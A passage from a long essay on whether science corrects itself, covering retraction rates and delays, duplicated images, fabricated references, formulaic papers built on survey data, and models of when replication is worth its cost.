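But many people who rely on papers are not specialists in the same area. Meta-analysts, for example, find trials by searching databases and may never have met anyone who works on the drug. Xu and colleagues (2025), in the *BMJ*, recalculated 3,902 meta-analyses after leaving out trials that journals had since retracted. The combined effect changed direction in 8.4% of them, and its statistical significance changed in 16%. Some of the affected reviews had informed clinical guidelines.

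If nobody has cited a paper for five years, a newcomer can't tell whether researchers found it to be wrong or just lost interest in the topic.

### How many papers journals retract, and why

The Retraction Watch Database is a public list started by Retraction Watch, a news site that covers problems in published research. It held over 55,000 retractions in February 2025, according to Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2025), and over 63,000 a year later. By late November 2026, Retraction Watch put the total at over 68,000. Some of this growth comes from old retractions that its staff added late. The record year was 2023, with more than 10,000 retractions. More than 8,000 of those came from journals owned by one publisher, Hindawi, according to Medical Brief's *Record 10 000 research papers retracted in 2023* (2023).

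Retraction is still rare. *Mapping Academic Integrity* (2025) counts about 49,000 retractions among nearly 42 million articles from 2000 to 2024, or one in 850. The rate in electrical engineering and computer science was about ten times the rate in physics. In *The Retraction Epidemic in Science Across Publishers, Fields, and Countries*, Venturini, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) used a different database and found almost the same overall rate, 0.12%, for papers published in 2021.

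Most retractions have little to do with anyone trying to use a finding. In *Learning from Retractions to Drive Prevention Strategies* (2026), the publisher MDPI sorted the retractions of 2025 by their most serious problem. Compromised peer review and *paper mills*, businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts, accounted for 43%. Another 23% involved citations, such as those added to inflate someone's statistics, and 15% involved manipulated images or data. The remaining 19% included honest mistakes. The sorting depended on judgment, since many notices are vague or list several problems, but it suggests that about two thirds of retractions concern how a paper got published or whom it cited, which an investigator can establish without testing the finding.

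### How long it takes

Retractions come about 2.4 years after publication on average, according to Wen Lele (2026) in China Science Daily. Venturini and colleagues found a median of two years for papers from the last decade, and Avi Blizovsky (2026), in the Israeli magazine Hayadan, gives about three years. These figures exclude flawed papers not yet retracted, so they understate how long a flawed paper typically stands.

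The time from complaint to notice would be a better measure of how well journals respond. Nobody has good figures for it, because journals seldom disclose when they first heard of a problem. Individual cases suggest the delay can be very long. Science's *Retractions lag for wave of suspect papers* (2024) describes journals that were still slow to respond years after whistleblowers questioned nearly 300 papers. In November 2026 Retraction Watch reported that the publisher Elsevier was still investigating a paper a year after allegations of plagiarism, even though an author had asked for a retraction.

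### What happened to papers with duplicated images

Measuring how often journals act requires a set of papers with known problems. The microbiologist Elisabeth Bik created one by searching 20,621 biomedical papers from 40 journals for repeated images. Bik, Casadevall and Fang (2016) reported that 782 of the papers, or 3.8%, contained inappropriate duplications, such as the same photograph used to represent two different experiments. At least half of these showed signs of deliberate manipulation, such as a copy that had been rotated, shifted or altered.

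Bik reported the papers to the journals. Five years later, the journals had corrected or retracted only about a third of them, a poor result for errors so easy to demonstrate. An editor can see that two images are identical without repeating an experiment, so no one can use the usual excuse that the critic lacked the right technique.

One journal did much better. Bik and colleagues (2018) worked with the editor of *Molecular and Cellular Biology* to examine 960 of its papers and found duplications in 59. The journal corrected 41, retracted 5 and took no action on 13. Most of the duplications seemed to be mistakes made while assembling figures. The journal probably did better because its editor had helped look for the problems and didn't need to be persuaded that they existed.

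Dealing with each published paper took the staff about six hours. When they screened accepted papers before publication, each one with a problem took about 30 minutes. Bik and colleagues estimated that, if this journal is typical, as many as 35,000 papers in the literature might deserve retraction for duplicated images alone. Venturini and colleagues counted about 31,000 retractions for any reason among papers published from 1992 to 2021.

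### Getting a criticism into print

Statistical errors take more explaining than copied images. In *A tragedy of errors* (*Nature*, 2016), the statistician David Allison and three colleagues described their attempts to correct such errors. They came across dozens of serious mistakes in papers on obesity and nutrition, and wrote to authors or journals about more than 25 of them. They stopped because this was taking too much of their time.

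A common mistake was to assign whole groups to a treatment and then analyse the people in them as if each had been assigned separately. Suppose that researchers give a diet programme to five schools and not to five others, and measure 50 pupils in each. Pupils at the same school resemble one another, since they eat the same lunches and live in the same area. If 5% of the variation in weight lies between schools, the 500 pupils carry only as much information as

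500 / (1 + 49 × 0.05) ≈ 145

independent pupils. An analysis that treats them as 500 will therefore find effects that aren't there far more often than 5% of the time. This is textbook statistics, so the critics should have had an easy case.

One group of critics who reported errors in papers found that journals often failed to explain where to send a criticism, and that editors who accepted that an error invalidated a paper were still reluctant to retract it. One publisher asked for about $1,700 to print a criticism in one of its journals and $2,100 in another. thevergetoday's *Science correction process problems report university alabama* reports that one retraction request took 11 months to win approval, and that in another case the group had waited 15 months for a substantive reply from the authors. The group may have picked unusually difficult cases. But they were established scientists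 writing about clear errors, and most people who happen to find a mistake would have given up sooner.

Hardwicke and colleagues (2022), in *Post-publication critique at top-ranked journals across scientific disciplines*, checked the policies of 330 leading journals in 22 fields and found that only 207 (63%) accepted letters or comments criticising a published paper. Journals that set limits typically allowed 1,000 words and 12 weeks from publication. The strictest word limit was 175 words, and the shortest deadline was two weeks.

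A 12-week deadline for letters excludes almost everyone who discovers an error by using a finding. The condensed matter physicist Peterson and Panofsky interviewed expected other groups to need about six months to reproduce a result, and his field is one of the quicker ones. Readers who spot a flaw while reading the paper can meet the deadline, but by the time a failed experiment reveals an error, the journal may no longer accept letters about it.

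Hardwicke and colleagues then drew a random sample of 2,066 papers from the journals that did accept criticism. Only 39 (1.9%) had received any. It is hard to believe that none of the other papers had a flaw worth a letter. Authors replied to 44 of the 58 critiques, and in 41 of those replies they maintained that their conclusions were unchanged. This leaves readers who aren't specialists with two opposing opinions and nothing to settle which is right.

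Authors could avoid this struggle by correcting themselves, since they often know the weaknesses of their work better than anyone. Rohrer and colleagues' Loss-of-Confidence Project invited psychologists to explain publicly why they no longer believed one of their own findings, and it published 13 statements. In a separate anonymous survey of 316 researchers, 44% said they had lost confidence in at least one of their findings. The respondents were volunteers, so the true share may be lower, but far more researchers have lost confidence in a finding than have said so publicly.

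Stigma probably explains part of it, because so many retractions involve misconduct that an honest author who asks for one risks looking like a cheat. In November 2026, a committee of the US National Academies recommended that editors judge a paper's reliability separately from any inquiry into who was at fault. Wen reports that the committee's chair, the cell biologist Randy Schekman, said one aim was to lower the psychological barrier for authors who have made an innocent mistake.

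### After the retraction

Researchers keep citing retracted papers. Thornhill (2026), in *Retracted, but still cited*, matched the Retraction Watch Database against an open index of citations and found 979,533 citations to retracted papers. About a third of those citations were made after the retraction, including at least 44,046 in 2024.

Some citations made after a retraction are unavoidable, because the citing paper may already be at the printer when the journal retracts the article. But half of the late citations came more than 614 days after the retraction, and a quarter came more than four years after. Few presented the retracted paper as an example of bad research. Hsiao and Schneider (2021) examined 13,252 passages in biomedical papers that cited an article after its retraction, and only 5.4% mentioned that it had been retracted.

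These figures are good evidence that notices fail to reach people, though they don't show how much later work depends on retracted findings. An author may miss a notice because they saved a copy of the article years ago or found the reference in someone else's bibliography. Many papers also exist as *preprints*, versions that authors post online before a journal accepts them. Retracting the journal article does not change the preprint, and Avissar-Whiting (2022) found that many preprints of retracted papers gave readers no warning.

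Chatbots can pass on retracted findings too. Thelwall and colleagues (2025) asked a small version of ChatGPT to assess the quality of 217 papers that journals had retracted or critics had seriously questioned. They repeated the request 30 times for each paper, and none of the 6,510 answers mentioned a retraction or the relevant errors. That model relied on what it had learned in training. A newer system that searches the web could learn of a retraction, but only if it checks the paper's status and the notice is easy to find.

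### Invented references

A recent audit looked at an error that should be even easier to correct than a duplicated image. A fabricated reference cites a paper that does not exist, and anyone can expose it by searching for the title. Topaz, Roguin and colleagues (2026), in *Fabricated citations*, used AI to check the references in almost 2.5 million biomedical papers published from January 2023 to February 2026. Nearly 3,000 papers contained at least one fabricated reference. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives the rates by year:

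| Published in | Papers with a fabricated reference |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| first seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |

Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of these papers were still uncorrected when the audit appeared in May 2026. Journals had therefore acted on about 50 of them.

The figure is a little unfair to journals. If about the same number of papers came out each year, roughly seven in ten of the affected papers were less than a year and a half old, and many retractions take longer than that. Journals may also not have known about most of the references before the audit. But if they didn't, that is a reason to doubt the everyday claim, because each paper had editors, reviewers and presumably some readers, and hardly any of them looked up a reference, failed to find the source and got the paper corrected.

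The audit tested whether anyone fixes a plain error that takes a minute to check. A paper with an invented reference may still report a true finding. The audit could not show whether the references came from paper mills, deliberate misconduct or careless use of AI, and according to Practical Neurology, it did not measure how many fabrications it had missed.

### Whether rising retractions are good news

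Defenders of self-correction reply that journals now retract far more papers than they used to, and do it faster. Venturini and colleagues calculate that the share of papers retracted doubled about every 5.6 years between 1992 and 2021. Taylor reports in *Retraction Watch Launches Its Database of Papers* that *Science* analysed the database in 2018 and suggested the growing number of retractions might reflect better policing. A 2013 study found that the average time to retraction had fallen from about 50 months before 2002 to 24 months since. Palmer reported in *The Scientist* that Daniele Fanelli, who studies scientific misconduct, called this "very good news" for self-correction.

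The fall in delays may be partly an illusion, as the study acknowledged, because recent papers have had less time to be retracted late. Suppose that half of all retractions always come after one year and half after six, so that the true average is 3.5 years. Someone looking in 2012 at papers published from 2003 onwards would see the one-year retractions for nine years of papers (2003 to 2011), but the six-year ones for only four (2003 to 2006). The average would be

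(9 × 1 + 4 × 6) / 13 ≈ 2.5 years,

although nothing had changed. The current average of 2.4 years, or 29 months, also gives no sign that journals have become faster since 2013.

The growing number of retractions is ambiguous for a different reason. The share of papers retracted equals the share that deserve it multiplied by the share of those that journals catch. If the retraction rate doubles, journals may be catching twice the share of bad papers, or bad papers may be twice as common. Differences between countries also make the rate hard to use as a measure of correction. Venturini and colleagues found that it doubled every 3.5 years in China, was flat or falling recently in the United States, and fell over three decades in Germany. The German decline probably doesn't mean that German science became steadily worse at correcting itself.

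Publishers also apply different standards. Oppenlaender (2026), in *How Ten Publishers Retract Research*, compared 46,087 retractions and found that practice varied on every dimension he measured. The Association for Computing Machinery describes its threshold for retraction as "extremely high", so its low retraction numbers are weak evidence of the quality of its papers.

Defenders are right that publishers have removed thousands of paper-mill articles that would once have stayed in the record, and are still removing them. In October 2026, one journal withdrew 119 papers during an investigation into suspected paper mills, according to Retraction Watch's *Bioengineered retracts 119 more papers as investigation continues* (2026). This is progress, but it comes from people looking for fraud, not from researchers whose experiments failed because they had relied on these papers.

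Retractions may also not be growing fast enough. At a doubling time of 5.6 years, the retraction rate grows by about 45% in three years, while the share of papers with fabricated references grew tenfold between 2023 and early 2026. Correction of this kind of error has almost certainly fallen further behind, though it is only one kind of problem, and retractions might have sped up since 2021, when Venturini and colleagues' trend ends.

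The National Academies committee wants journals to finish most reviews of a single paper within 12 weeks and nearly all within six months. It also wants them to search for problems themselves instead of waiting for complaints. The Academies postponed publication of the committee's own report in November 2026 after *Science* found references that looked fabricated, as Blizovsky describes. The National Academies' *Statement on Publication of New Report* (2026) says that the cited works were real but that some authors' first names were wrong. Staff rechecked every citation, and the report came out five days late.

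The committee's most useful proposal may be that journals disclose when they first learned of a problem. Researchers could then measure the delay between the complaint and the published notice, and find out whether journals are getting faster.

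## Results that nobody reads or uses

A journal can act on an error only after somebody notices it. In the argument from use, people notice errors in findings they need for their own work, so coverage, the first of the six conditions, depends on demand for the findings.

### How many papers go uncited

The easiest way to look for unused results is to count the papers that are never cited. Popular estimates of their number are far too high. Harzing (2025) traces two of these estimates in *Myth busted*. A 1990 news item in *Science* reported that 55% of papers received no citations within five years, but the count included editorials, obituaries and meeting abstracts, which few people would expect to be cited. The analyst who had supplied the data looked at articles alone and found that about 22% of science articles from 1984 were uncited by the end of 1988. The claim that 90% of papers are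 never cited comes from a 2007 magazine article, whose editor had apparently heard it in a lecture.

A blog post debunked the 90% figure in 2014, with little effect. Harzing found 15 works that cited the post. Only four reported its conclusion correctly, and another four cited it in support of the myth.

*Zero Impact* (Nicolaisen and Frandsen, 2019) gives better figures. It counts how many documents from 1996 to 2015 in Scopus, a large publication database, were still uncited in December 2018.

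| Field | Uncited journal articles | Uncited documents of all kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Arts and humanities | 33% | 38% |
| Social sciences | 22% | 29% |
| Engineering | 20% | 30% |
| Medicine | 18% | 23% |
| Computer science | 16% | 27% |
| Mathematics | 16% | 22% |
| Physics and astronomy | 11% | 19% |

The newest of these papers had only about three years to be cited, so the final uncited shares will be lower. Extra time makes the most difference in the arts and humanities and the social sciences, where first citations come slowly. Articles from the late 1990s in those fields were about as likely to have been cited as articles in other fields.

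Averages for whole fields also hide large differences. According to Times Higher Education's *How much research goes completely uncited?* (2018), the share of publications still uncited after five years ranged from 3% in catalysis to 77% in the visual and performing arts. *Citation Analysis of Computer Systems Papers* (2023) found that 1.5% of papers from computer systems conferences were uncited after five years, and quoted an estimate of 44.8% for computer science as a whole.

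### Cited, read and relied on

Most scientific articles, then, get cited at least once, but this does little to support the everyday claim, because researchers often cite findings without relying on them. Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2020), in *Status drives how we cite*, asked authors how much particular references had influenced the research choices in their papers. They received answers from 9,380 authors about 17,154 references. For 54% of the references, the influence was minor or very minor, such as an added sentence in the discussion. Many authors knew little about a reference beyond its abstract.

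Rarely cited papers are also the least likely to have a major influence on the papers that cite them, such as by shaping the choice of theory or method. The chance was about 6% for a reference with a single citation and about 16% for one with 1,000 citations. So a paper that has been cited once has probably never been used in the way the argument requires.

Only about 15% of the authors whom Teplitskiy and colleagues contacted finished the survey, and people may not remember what influenced them. But other evidence also suggests that many citations are perfunctory. Chen and colleagues combined two collections of citations that other researchers had labelled by purpose, and 43% of the 27,052 citations gave only background. The collections were meant for training software, so they may not be typical. Bornmann and Leibel describe authors who copy references from other papers without reading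 the cited works.

Citation counts can also miss real use. More than 11,000 articles name Publish or Perish, Harzing's software for analysing citations, but only about 2,000 of them formally cite it. Laboratories follow published protocols without citing them. A group that tries to use a result, fails and moves on may have no paper in which to cite it, although such an attempt could expose an error.

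### A simple model of coverage

A small model shows how much use a literature needs. Suppose that researchers publish *N* findings a year and start *B* projects that build on them, and that each project relies on *k* findings drawn at random. The chance that one project misses a particular finding is 1 − *k*/*N*. If the projects choose independently, the chance that all of them miss it is

(1 − *k*/*N*)^*B* ≈ exp(−*Bk*/*N*),

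where the approximation is good because *k* is tiny compared with *N*. The quantity *Bk*/*N* is the average number of uses per finding. When it is 2, about 14% of findings go unused, even though there are enough uses to cover every finding twice.

Teplitskiy and colleagues cite an estimate that the most cited 10% of papers receive as much as half of all citations. *The Gerontocratization of Science* (2024) reports that citations have become more unequally distributed over time. One reason is that researchers treat citation counts as a sign of quality when deciding what to read. *A simulation-based analysis of the impact of rhetorical citations in science* points out that this brings the most cited papers still more citations. Teplitskiy and colleagues tested part of this by showing randomly chosen authors how often their references had been cited. Authors who saw the counts gave lower ratings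 to papers in the bottom half of the citation ranking, even though they had cited those papers themselves.

When uses concentrate on a few popular findings, more findings go unused, because repeat uses of the same finding don't reduce the number left unused. Suppose that a tenth of findings attract half of all uses, and that the average is two uses per finding. The popular tenth then average ten uses each, and the rest about 1.1. If uses fall at random within each group, the unused share is about 0.9 × exp(−1.1), or 30%.

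| Average uses per finding | Unused if projects choose at random | Unused if a tenth of findings attract half the uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 52% |
| 2 | 14% | 30% |
| 3 | 5% | 17% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 6% |

Not every use of a finding implicitly tests it. If only one use in four does, and findings are used twice on average, then each finding gets an average of half a test. In that case, 61% of findings go untested if projects choose which findings to use at random, and 69% do if attention is concentrated on some findings. Later work had left 28% of major fly-immunity claims untested, which would correspond to an average of about 1.3 tests per claim in the random version of the model.

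In the model, coverage falls when many papers add findings without building on anyone else's. The growth of science does not by itself reduce it. NCSES's *Discovery* (2026), from the US government's centre for science statistics, counts 3.5 million science and engineering articles in 2024, 61% more than in 2014. But if each new paper also builds on earlier ones, *B* grows along with *N* and the ratio stays the same. Consistent with this, *Modeling a Century of Citation Distributions* (2008) found that the share of uncited papers had fallen, and that it depended mainly on the number of references available per paper published.

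### Whether an unused error does any harm

A defender of self-correction can accept all this and reply that it doesn't matter. The argument is simple:

1. A false finding does harm only if somebody relies on it.
2. Anybody who relies on it puts it to the test.
3. So a false finding is either harmless or on its way to being exposed.

Many results are never read or used, which is a good argument against checking papers at random. Most researchers will never encounter most of the errors in 3.5 million articles, and the worst papers may be among the least used. The Brazilian science magazine Pesquisa FAPESP describes a study of "predatory" journals, which publish papers for a fee without proper peer review. About six in ten of the sampled articles had no citations, so paying to replicate articles from these journals would mostly correct claims that nobody had noticed.

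The second premise is false, as the mislabelled cell lines showed. The first is true only if "relies on" includes people who never chose the finding individually. A systematic reviewer is supposed to include every study that meets the criteria, however obscure. The meta-analysis then weights each study by its statistical precision, so a large trial that no one has cited counts for more than a small famous one, even if the large trial is unsound.

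In November 2020 Ahmed Elgazzar and colleagues in Egypt posted a preprint reporting that ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug, greatly reduced deaths from COVID-19. Andrew Hill of the University of Liverpool and colleagues included this trial in a meta-analysis, which found 56% fewer deaths among patients given the drug. Then Jack Lawrence, a medical student in London, read the preprint for an assignment and found copied text and data that did not match the reported results. The preprint server withdrew the preprint in July 2021. When Hill's team left out the trials that looked fraudulent or had a high risk of bias, they no longer found a significant effect on survival.

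Supporters of ivermectin had publicised this preprint widely, but Hill's team would have had the same reason to include it if nobody else had read it. Pooling it with other trials did not expose the problem, which came to light only when somebody read the preprint closely and looked at the data.

Databases and the training data of AI models also take in papers in bulk, whether or not anyone has cited them.

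Someone may also use a neglected result later, as happened with the 1878 figure for gold in seawater. Nicolaisen and Frandsen mention "sleeping beauties", papers that attract attention only after years of neglect, and cite a study of demography in which an uncited article's chance of being cited did not decline with age. By the time someone needs an old result, its authors may have retired and the data may be gone. Checking every unused result in advance would be wasteful, but someone about to build an expensive project on one has good reason to check it first.

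### Thousands of papers from one survey

The argument that unused errors are harmless is also based on looking at one finding at a time. Many weak papers can together mislead people even if hardly anyone relies on any one of them.

The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) interviews and examines around 10,000 people in the United States in each two-year cycle. Anyone can download the data. The latest release has over 700 variables, which makes nearly 245,000 possible pairs, and software can test a pair in seconds. A formulaic paper reports an association between the two variables in one pair, such as a blood measurement and a disease.

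Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, found 341 papers of this type from the previous decade. The number averaged four a year from 2014 to 2021, then rose to 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in roughly the first nine months of 2024. Many of the papers used only part of the available data without giving a reason. Of 14 papers on one measure of inflammation, ten left out years they could have included. Two of the 14 linked the measure to diabetes, one using data from 2003 to 2018 and the other using data from 2017 to 2020. Choosing the years after seeing the results makes it easy to get a significant association.

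Depression was the most common condition, with 28 papers, nearly all of which linked it to a different predictor or group of predictors. Suchak and colleagues treated the 28 results as one study and found that only 13 passed a correction for multiple testing, which limits the expected share of false positives among the results that pass.

That number depends on their choice of a strict correction, the Benjamini–Yekutieli method. The more common Benjamini–Hochberg method would pass all 28, because even the weakest result had a p-value of 0.044. But both calculations assume that researchers tried only the 28 analyses they published. If they had tried 200 and the other 172 had produced nothing significant, the more common method would also pass only 13. With 700 variables to choose from, 200 attempts is plausible. There is little reason yet to believe the 15 results that failed, though they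 may be true.

Many of these papers also duplicate one another. *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era* (Maupin, Suchak and colleagues, 2025) found 411 NHANES papers that studied the same exposure and outcome as another paper, with at most small changes such as a different range of years. The number rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024. Six papers in one year linked the same diet and lifestyle score to chronic kidney disease.

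Six papers that draw on the same survey share whatever is wrong with it, but when they agree, they look like a finding and five replications. Suppose each reports a result two standard errors from zero, which chance would produce about 5% of the time. A reader who pools them as six independent studies gets 2 × √6 ≈ 4.9 standard errors, which chance would produce about once in a million times. Careful meta-analysts avoid counting the same people twice when they notice the overlap.

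AI probably explains some of the growth, though the papers seldom show how their authors wrote them. Maupin and colleagues showed that producing papers with AI would be easy. They had AI models rewrite published NHANES papers with altered numbers, which took about two hours per paper. A leading plagiarism detector found no more than 5% overlap with any single source, too little to alert an editor.

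The problem extends beyond one survey. In *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026) examined 36 health datasets and found signs that paper mills had exploited nine of them. Papers using those nine rose from 7,655 in 2022 to 23,005 in 2025, which was 11,577 more than the earlier trend predicted. GRADE Working Group's *Do you Know Where Your Data are Coming From?* (2026) passed on the warning to people who rate medical evidence for guidelines. The excess may include honest work, since better software helps honest researchers too. It is well under 1% of the world's yearly output of papers, but it is concentrated in a few topics, where it can easily outnumber careful work.

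In the coverage model, these papers raise *N* but add little to *B*, because they rely on the survey data rather than on earlier findings. Suppose a field has 100 findings with an average of two uses each, and 100 formulaic papers add one finding each. If users can't tell the two kinds apart, the average drops to one use and the share of findings that nobody uses rises from 14% to 37%. If users recognise the formulaic papers and ignore them, the original findings get as much testing as before.

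Readers seem not to have distinguished a careful analysis of vitamin D and depression from simpler ones. Maupin and colleagues describe a careful analysis of NHANES data in which the association between low vitamin D and depression disappeared after adjustment for diet quality and access to food. Three simpler papers reported the association, and together they had 30 citations, against two for the careful one. The numbers are small, and some of the citations may be critical, but someone who judged the question by counting papers or citations would get the wrong answer.

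## What dedicated replication adds and what it costs

Dedicated replication can check findings that no later work builds on. It is also usually a better test than later work that relies on a finding, because its designers can work out in advance how likely it is to detect an error.

In 1998 the psychologist Roy Baumeister and colleagues reported that people who had just resisted a temptation did worse on a demanding task, an effect called ego depletion. Among their 67 participants, the difference was about two standard deviations. In 2016, 23 laboratories ran a replication with 2,141 participants and found a difference of 0.04 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.15. A study that precise would detect a true effect of 0.2 standard deviations about 95% of the time.

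If a replication with 95% power fails, someone who gave the finding a 50% chance of being true should lower that to 5%. A difficult laboratory technique that fails 60% of the time when the finding is true and 90% of the time when it is false would have to fail eight times to lower the estimate that far. The 23 laboratories also had a clear target, registered their plan in advance, and always intended to publish the result.

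A replication can still be hard to interpret. Devezer and Buzbas argue in *Minimum Viable Experiment to Replicate* that most replication experiments involve confounding factors, so something other than the treatment may explain the result. A successful replication can also leave a wrong explanation in place. Davis-Stober, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2025) discuss the "Mozart effect", a temporary improvement in spatial reasoning after listening to a Mozart sonata, in *How can we make sound replication decisions?*. Later experiments found that the improvement was much smaller than first reported. They also found that it came from the listener's mood, which can improve without music, and repeating the original experiment could not have identified mood as the cause.

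The main drawback of dedicated replication is that it takes too many resources to do for every published finding. The ego-depletion study needed 23 laboratories to test one claim, and the cancer biology project completed only 50 of its 193 planned experiments. AI agents that reproduce papers cheaply may make this more feasible for some kinds of research.

### Peirce's economy of research

Peirce thought inquiry corrects itself if people persist in it, but he also worked out when to stop a particular study. Mapping Ignorance's *The Grand Bazaar of Wisdom (2)* (2013) describes his 1879 note as the first known use of modern economic techniques on a problem of this kind. In *§23. Economy of Research*, Peirce assumes that as knowledge becomes more precise, its value rises more and more slowly while its cost rises faster and faster. Beyond some point, further precision is not worth the money. He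 concludes that researchers should begin with the most rewarding study and continue it until more work is no more rewarding than starting another.

His example in *§14. The Evaluation of Exactitude* is a comic survey of the route from San Francisco to the Mission Dolores. The surveyor measured the first part of the distance at great expense and took the rest from a driver's guess. Suppose the guess is typically off by 500 feet, and a cheap measurement of the first part is typically off by 50 feet. The total is then typically off by √(500² + 50²) ≈ 502 feet. A perfect measurement of the first part would reduce this only to 500 feet.

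This is a good argument against replicating everything, but it also counts against replicating almost nothing. If returns diminish, the first independent check of an important claim is worth more than the tenth, and in many fields most claims have never been independently checked. Peirce added that a result used only to confirm an independent one may be valuable even if it is not very certain. A modest replication may therefore be worth doing where a 23-laboratory study would not be.

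### When more replication makes little difference

McElreath and Smaldino (2015), in *Replication, Communication, and the Population Dynamics of Scientific Discovery*, modelled a whole literature instead of a single claim. Their assumptions are simple:

1. Every hypothesis is true or false, and a fixed share of new ones are true.
2. Each researcher tests either a new hypothesis or a randomly chosen published one.
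3. True hypotheses give positive results more often than false ones.
4. Readers judge a hypothesis only by its tally, the number of published positive results minus the number of published negative ones.

More replication moved more hypotheses to high tallies, but it had very little effect on how likely a hypothesis with a given tally was to be true. That likelihood depended much more on the share of new hypotheses that were true and the rate of false positives.

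This follows from Bayes' rule. The table shows a hypothetical case in which one new hypothesis in 1,000 is true, as might happen in a search through many genes, and studies have 80% power.

| Positive results, with no negative ones | Chance the hypothesis is true, 5% false positives | Chance the hypothesis is true, 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 7% |
| 2 | 20% | 86% |
| 3 | 80% | 99.8% |

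One successful replication at the lower false-positive rate gives more assurance than two at the higher rate. Better theories help in the same way. If one new hypothesis in ten is true, a single successful replication raises the chance that a finding is true to 97%, even with a 5% false-positive rate.

McElreath and Smaldino also found that publishing a failed replication is typically more informative than publishing a successful one. A positive result usually shifts belief in a single claim further than a negative one, but when most published claims are false, failures are much more common, and publishing them discredits many false claims. This worked even when replications had only 50% power, which weakens the objection that unskilled replicators do more harm than good.

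The model holds the false positive rate fixed at any level of replication. McElreath and Smaldino worry that this is wrong, because laboratories with careless methods can publish more and place more students in jobs if nobody checks their results. If replication discouraged such methods, it would reduce false positives, and the amount of replication would matter a great deal after all.

### Replicating only what interests people

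Lewandowsky and Oberauer (2020), in *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science*, compared two policies. In their simulation, researchers run 100 studies, about nine of which test real effects. With 80% power and the usual significance threshold, the expected number of significant results is

0.8 × 9 + 0.05 × 91 ≈ 12.

Under the first policy, researchers replicate all 12 findings before publishing. Under the second, they publish immediately, and other researchers replicate only the findings that attract interest, roughly the most cited tenth. Both policies confirm about the same number of true findings of interest, but the first takes about ten more studies, or 10% more work.

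The extra work is greater when researchers have a good theory to guide them, because more of their results are then significant and need replicating. With a perfect theory, the extra work approaches 40%, and it reaches 50% or more if they also replicate well-supported findings of no effect. Waiting still had an advantage when Lewandowsky and Oberauer raised the false positive rate to 20% to represent flexible analysis. They say this advantage disappears only if every finding is equally interesting.

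However, they include the cost of running studies but not the harm from believing false findings. Under the second policy, about four false findings stay in print without a replication. Replicating everything first would remove nearly all of them, but would take roughly 2.7 extra replications for each. It would still require fewer studies overall if each of those findings went on to waste three studies of the same size. Findings that interest nobody seldom do that much damage, but some do, as when a meta-analysis includes an obscure trial. Lewandowsky and Oberauer single out clinical trials as especially dangerous places to trust unreplicated results.

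The second policy also works only if people notice when a replication fails. Lewandowsky and Oberauer doubt that people do now, so they propose publishing new findings provisionally and banning citations and media coverage of them for perhaps a year. If a replication succeeded, the replicators would become coauthors of the permanent version. If it failed, the journal would withdraw the paper and credit the replicators publicly. If nobody tried to replicate the paper, the journal would make it permanent and note that nobody had tried.

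### Choosing what to replicate

Interest alone is a crude guide to what to replicate, since a famous finding may already be secure. In *Deciding What to Replicate*, Isager, van Aert and colleagues (2023) define a study's *replication value* as a function of how important it is and how uncertain its findings are. They suggest choosing studies by citation count and sample size, according to FORRT's guide for replicators, *Choosing the Target Study*. For example, Baumeister's ego-depletion paper had 67 participants and 1,974 citations by the end of 2019. A 2011 study of whether seeing the American flag makes people more conservative had 70 participants and 54 citations by the same date. The samples were similar in size but the ego-depletion paper was cited far more, so it was the better target on these measures.

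Citations take years to accumulate, and by then other people have built on the finding. A replicator who waits for citations gives up some of the speed that makes a deliberate check attractive.

The best choice also depends on what people want to know. Davis-Stober and colleagues argue that a vaccine intended for billions of people justifies large, expensive replications because an error could harm so many. But a psychologist testing a theory that makes several predictions may learn more by testing a second prediction than by repeating the first test. This is the strongest case for relying on later work, though it applies to theories, not the individual findings that support them.

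### Who should do the replicating

Romero's simulations of self-correction led him to ask how a community should divide replication work. In *Who Should Do Replication Labor?*, he sets three requirements: replicators should have no stake in the result, several of them should test the same finding, and the work should be good for their careers.

Pashler and Harris propose that anyone who wants to build on a finding should first repeat the original study. This comes closest to making later use of a finding a proper test of it, but Romero points out that such users want the finding to hold up. Like drug companies, they also have little reason to publish a failed replication.

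Other schemes have different weaknesses. Original authors can replicate their own work before publishing, but they may repeat their mistakes. Daryl Bem reported nine experiments supporting precognition, the supposed ability to sense future events, and other psychologists still did not believe him. Students can do replications as part of their training, though original authors may blame a failed replication on the students' inexperience. Large collaborations are more convincing, but Romero expects enthusiasm for them to fade once they are no longer new, because a scientist gets little credit for being one of 51 authors.

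His own proposal is a separate career for *confirmation researchers*, who would mainly replicate studies, reanalyse data and carry out meta-analyses. Universities would not judge them by whether their results were positive. This would also remove the opposite bias, which arises because replicators now get the most attention for overturning a famous result. The proposal is expensive, and other scientists might still treat the job as second-class. But it is the only one of these schemes that gives someone a lasting reason to check findings and report the outcome either way.

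### What happens after a failed replication

Even a perfect replication corrects nothing if people go on relying on the original. Researchers have mostly studied this by counting citations.

Von Hippel (2022), in *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?*, followed 98 psychology articles from 2008 whose replications appeared in 2015. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, studied 80 papers from three replication projects covering psychology, economics, and the journals *Nature* and *Science*. *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (2023) has the largest sample, with 228 papers that failed to replicate.

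| Study | Citations after a failed replication | Later citing papers that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| von Hippel | 5–9% lower than after a success, not statistically significant | under 3% cited the replication |
| Serra-Garcia and Gneezy | no significant change relative to papers that replicated | 12% acknowledged the failure |
| *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* | 14% lower on average over 14 years | not given in its summary |

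Serra-Garcia and Gneezy also found that papers that failed to replicate had an average of 153 more citations than the others, or about 16 more a year. Gelman pointed out in a 2024 blog post that the press release misreported this as "153 times more". He also agreed with Carol Ting, who had written to him about the study, that one replication's p-value is a poor basis for sorting papers into replicable and nonreplicable. The gap may not hold within psychology. Arslan (2019), in *Revised*, found practically no difference in citations between the two groups in the psychology project. The original authors in both groups also cited their own papers about equally often, though they presumably knew the replication outcome.

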